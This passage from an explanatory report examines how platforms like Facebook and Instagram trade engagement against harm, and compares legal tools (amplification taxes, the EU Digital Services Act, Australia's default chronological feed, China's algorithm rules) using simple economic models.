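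In August 2021, Facebook announced that it was gradually expanding tests that put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares for political content. Its head of feed ranking said that for sensitive topics such as politics, the downsides of engagement measures outweighed the benefits. Hagey and Horwitz give no figures for the effect on usage. The change came after user surveys and the criticism that followed the attack on the US Capitol, so Facebook didn't act entirely unprompted.

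### Teen safety at Instagram

Lawsuits have since revealed more internal estimates. Most concern account settings and time limits rather than ranking weights, but the trade-off is the same. Instagram's growth team had calculated by 2020 that making teenagers' accounts private by default would lose the platform 1.5 million monthly teen users a year, according to *Meta’s Unsealed Internal Documents Prove Years of Deliberate Harm and Inaction* (2025), a summary of a plaintiffs' brief by the campaign group The Tech Oversight Project.

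According to After Babel's *Meta's Child Sex-Trafficking Problem*, the same brief quotes an estimate that private accounts would have prevented 5.4 million unwanted direct-message interactions a day. That is about 2 billion a year, or roughly 1,300 for each teen user Meta expected to lose in the first year. Meta shelved the change, then launched a narrower one in March 2021 that made accounts private by default only for new users under 16, though Meta also stopped adults from messaging minors who didn't follow them.

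If both estimates are accurate, then by shelving the change Meta accepted more than a thousand unwanted contacts for each teenager it kept on Instagram, which is close to a harm weight. But the plaintiffs chose which documents to quote, and the two numbers measure different things. In POLITICO's *Court filing alleges staff at social media giants compared their platforms to drugs*, a Meta spokesperson said the company stands by its record, and Google called the allegations about YouTube "simply not true".

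Firms sometimes make a protective feature optional, which lets them show they have acted while giving up little. Instagram tested hiding like counts between 2019 and 2021 "to make it less of a competition", then left the choice to users, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *Why social media platforms thrive (despite making users worse off)*. Only 1.8% of teenagers adopted its optional reminders to take a break, and 8.7% adopted an optional mode that silences notifications at night, according to internal documents shown at a trial in August 2026 and reported by SBS. Instagram's director of product design conceded that the company knew fewer people would use such tools if they weren't on by default.

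Meta settled the states' case that month. Many of the safeguards it agreed to are on by default, including a two-hour time limit that teenagers can turn off only with a parent's permission, according to Fortune (2026). Platformer, a technology newsletter, reports that Meta admitted no wrongdoing and had warned that damages could reach $1.4 trillion. Meta had once been unwilling to lose 1.5 million teen users, but it accepted a direct limit on teenagers' time when the alternative became expensive enough.

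### Four legal tools

These cases suggest that firms will make changes that cost them nothing and some that outsiders demand. Law can lead firms to reduce harm further, even when doing so lowers usage. Four kinds of law do this in quite different ways.

| Tool | Effect on what the firm maximises | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on amplification | Subtracts a charge that grows with amplification | Academic proposal |
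| EU duty to assess and reduce risks | Adds the expected cost of a fine, but leaves the weights to the firm | In force; preliminary finding against TikTok in February 2026 |
| Australian default feed | Switches off personalised ranking unless the user asks for it | Government was moving ahead with the plan in September 2026 |
| Chinese content duties | Tell the firm what to promote and what to avoid | In force since March 2022 |

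Solferino (2026), in *Platform-Driven Hate Speech*, models the tax by treating hate as a contagious disease. If $I$ is the share of people who spread hate and $\gamma$ is how strongly the platform amplifies it, the platform earns

$$aI(P_0+\gamma)-\frac b2\gamma^2-\tau\gamma$$

where $a$ is the revenue from each unit of attention, $P_0$ is the attention hate would get without amplification, $b$ sets how fast the costs of amplifying rise, and $\tau$ is the tax. If $I$ stayed fixed, the most profitable amplification would be $(aI-\tau)/b$, or zero if that is negative. With Solferino's values of $a=1$ and $b=0.2$, and 8% of people spreading hate, amplification would be 0.4 without a tax, 0.2 with a tax of 0.04, and zero with a tax of 0.08 or more.

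In the full model, less amplification also leads fewer people to start spreading hate. Early on, each spreader recruits $2(1+\gamma)$ others before stopping. Solferino reports that the best tax, 0.122, ends amplification and cuts the share of spreaders by about 95%, from 7.9% to 0.4%.

That result conflicts with the model's equations. Before the tax, the number of spreaders can hold steady only if each recruits exactly one replacement, which requires 35% of the population to be open to recruitment, but in the reported results it is 84%. If amplification starts at the reported 0.43, solving the paper's steady-state conditions with its parameters shows the tax reducing spreaders by about a third, from about 3.1% of the population to 2.1%. The tax couldn't come close to eliminating them, because even without amplification each early spreader recruits two others.

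The argument for charging firms for harm doesn't depend on these numbers, though someone has to measure amplification. Solferino suggests that a regulator could use the amount of hate speech a platform removes as a stand-in, but a firm could then lower its tax bill by removing less.

A tax on advertising revenue is easier to collect. Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2024), in *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare*, show that such taxes can improve welfare in their model. A 25% tax lowers the revenue from every post by the same proportion, so it changes their order only if the firm also weighs something that isn't taxed, such as harm. In the earlier four-post example, a firm with a harm weight of 4 shows posts A and B. After the tax, A scores 7.5 − 3.2 = 4.3 and D scores 4.5, so D replaces A.

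The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets procedures for managing risk. Article 34 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess each year the risks their services pose, including risks to minors, public health, elections and fundamental rights. Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks, which can include changing the recommender system. Neither article sets a harm weight or a cap. The firm proposes how to measure harm and what to do about it, and regulators and auditors can object.

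A firm that breaches the duty can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. For a firm with revenue of $100 billion, a 5% chance of the full fine is an expected loss of $300 million, which would justify giving up 0.3% of revenue to comply. A mild demotion usually costs less than that, but the strict browser filter would have cost Facebook far more in lost advertising. Firms can give up less revenue by changing only their European feeds.

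*Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found TikTok in breach of the DSA for addictive design, citing infinite scroll, autoplay and push recommendations. The finding concerns features that keep people watching, so the DSA's duty extends well beyond the ranking formula. The duty's vagueness allows this breadth but also makes it hard for a firm to know when it has done enough.

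*Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes Australia's plan to make chronological feeds the default and algorithmic feeds opt-in. The DSA already requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling, but few people use Instagram's optional tools, which suggests that changing the default would affect many more people. Meta objects that people say they prefer chronological feeds but then engage less with them. The 2020 experiments support the claim about engagement, since time spent fell by 10–20%. Hutchinson replies that less scrolling might be good for society even if it is bad for the platforms.

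A stronger objection is that the rule doesn't target harm. The same experiments found more untrustworthy content in near-chronological feeds, although abuse on Facebook became less common. A default without personalised ranking could also remove useful harm penalties, unless the law allowed platforms to keep them. A platform that loses money on the default also has an incentive to keep asking users to switch.

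China's rules on algorithmic recommendation, which took effect on 1 March 2022, go furthest in prescribing content. They require providers to promote "mainstream" values and "positive energy" and to let users turn personalised recommendations off. They also forbid algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. The state thus decides which content the ranking rewards. Rewards can backfire, as the celebrity sleep reminders did on a Chinese short-video platform about eight weeks after the rules took effect, though the rules may not have prompted that campaign.

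### Free expression and the power to define harm

A government that can set the weight on "harmful" content can use it against its opponents, and demotion is harder to notice than removal. Critics of regulation fear this power, and China's rules are the clearest example of it. In the US, the Supreme Court held in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that choosing and arranging other people's posts can be protected expression, so a law requiring platforms to demote legal but hostile speech would face a serious constitutional challenge. The Court left open how far this protection covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour.

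A procedural duty leaves more of these judgements to firms, but it can still lead them to suppress harmless speech. If a firm risks a fine for each harmful post it misses and nothing for each harmless one it demotes, it will set a low threshold for demotion. When a harm is rare, most of the posts demoted using an ordinary classifier could be harmless. The DSA tries to counter this by requiring platforms to consider freedom of expression, among other rights. Regulators could make that more than a formality by requiring firms to report how many harmless posts they demote, estimated from random samples that people have checked.

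Politics can also influence these decisions when firms make them. Facebook's policy staff reportedly considered which party's publishers a demotion would hurt, and TikTok reportedly prioritized politicians' complaints. People can at least challenge a published rule in court.

### Would one rule for everyone cost firms less?

When a browser extension hid toxic posts, rival sites gained about 80% of the time that the filtered platforms lost. Suppose two firms each earn 100, and a firm that limits harm loses 5, of which 4 goes to its rival. Each firm then earns:

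| | Rival does nothing | Rival limits harm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm does nothing | 100 | 104 |
| Firm limits harm | 95 | 99 |

Now suppose that satisfied staff, a better reputation and a clear conscience are together worth 3 to a firm that limits harm. If it acts alone, it gets 98, less than the 100 it gets if neither firm acts. If its rival acts, it still does better by doing nothing, which gets it 104 rather than 102. Yet both firms would prefer that both act (102) than that neither does (100). A rule that binds both would produce the outcome they prefer, which they wouldn't reach by choosing separately.

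This may be one reason firms under pressure call for common standards. When the states sued in 2023, Meta said it was disappointed that they hadn't worked with the whole industry on standards for teenagers' apps, according to Platformer. The newsletter argues that Meta's rivals should now have to make the same changes. Even under a common rule, each firm in the example still loses 1 because people spend some of the time away from social media altogether. If limiting harm were worth only 0.5 to each firm, both would oppose the rule.

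The DSA's risk duties apply only to platforms with more than 45 million users, so people who want harsher content can move to smaller services. However, users in the six-week browser experiment didn't turn to more toxic sites.

Banchio and colleagues study competition of this kind in a model with a dominant platform and a weaker rival. Some users, whom they call rational, consider the harm when choosing a platform, while naive users don't. The dominant platform can limit harmful content to attract both groups, or show as much of it as possible and keep only the naive users.

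A simplified version shows how a legal limit changes that choice. Suppose the dominant platform earns $1+h$ per user, where $h$ is the harmful share of its feed, and 30% of users are rational and leave once $h$ exceeds 0.2. Keeping everyone by setting $h=0.2$ earns 1.2 per person in the market, while showing only harmful content earns $0.7\times2=1.4$, so the platform lets the rational users go. If a law caps $h$ at 0.5, the second strategy earns only $0.7\times1.5=1.05$. Keeping the rational users is now more profitable than losing them, so a fairly loose cap leads the platform to voluntarily cut $h$ to 0.2, well below the legal limit.

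The same model gives reason to doubt that competition policy can substitute for limits on content. When few users are rational, measures that weaken the dominant platform's advantage, such as making it easier for users to move their data elsewhere, don't make users better off. When such measures do lead rational users to leave, the dominant platform has less reason to limit harm to those who stay. Banchio and colleagues therefore recommend combining competition policy with limits on content and efforts to make users more aware of the harm. But limits on content have a drawback too, because as the dominant platform becomes safer, more users join it and the rival that might have restrained it loses its customers.
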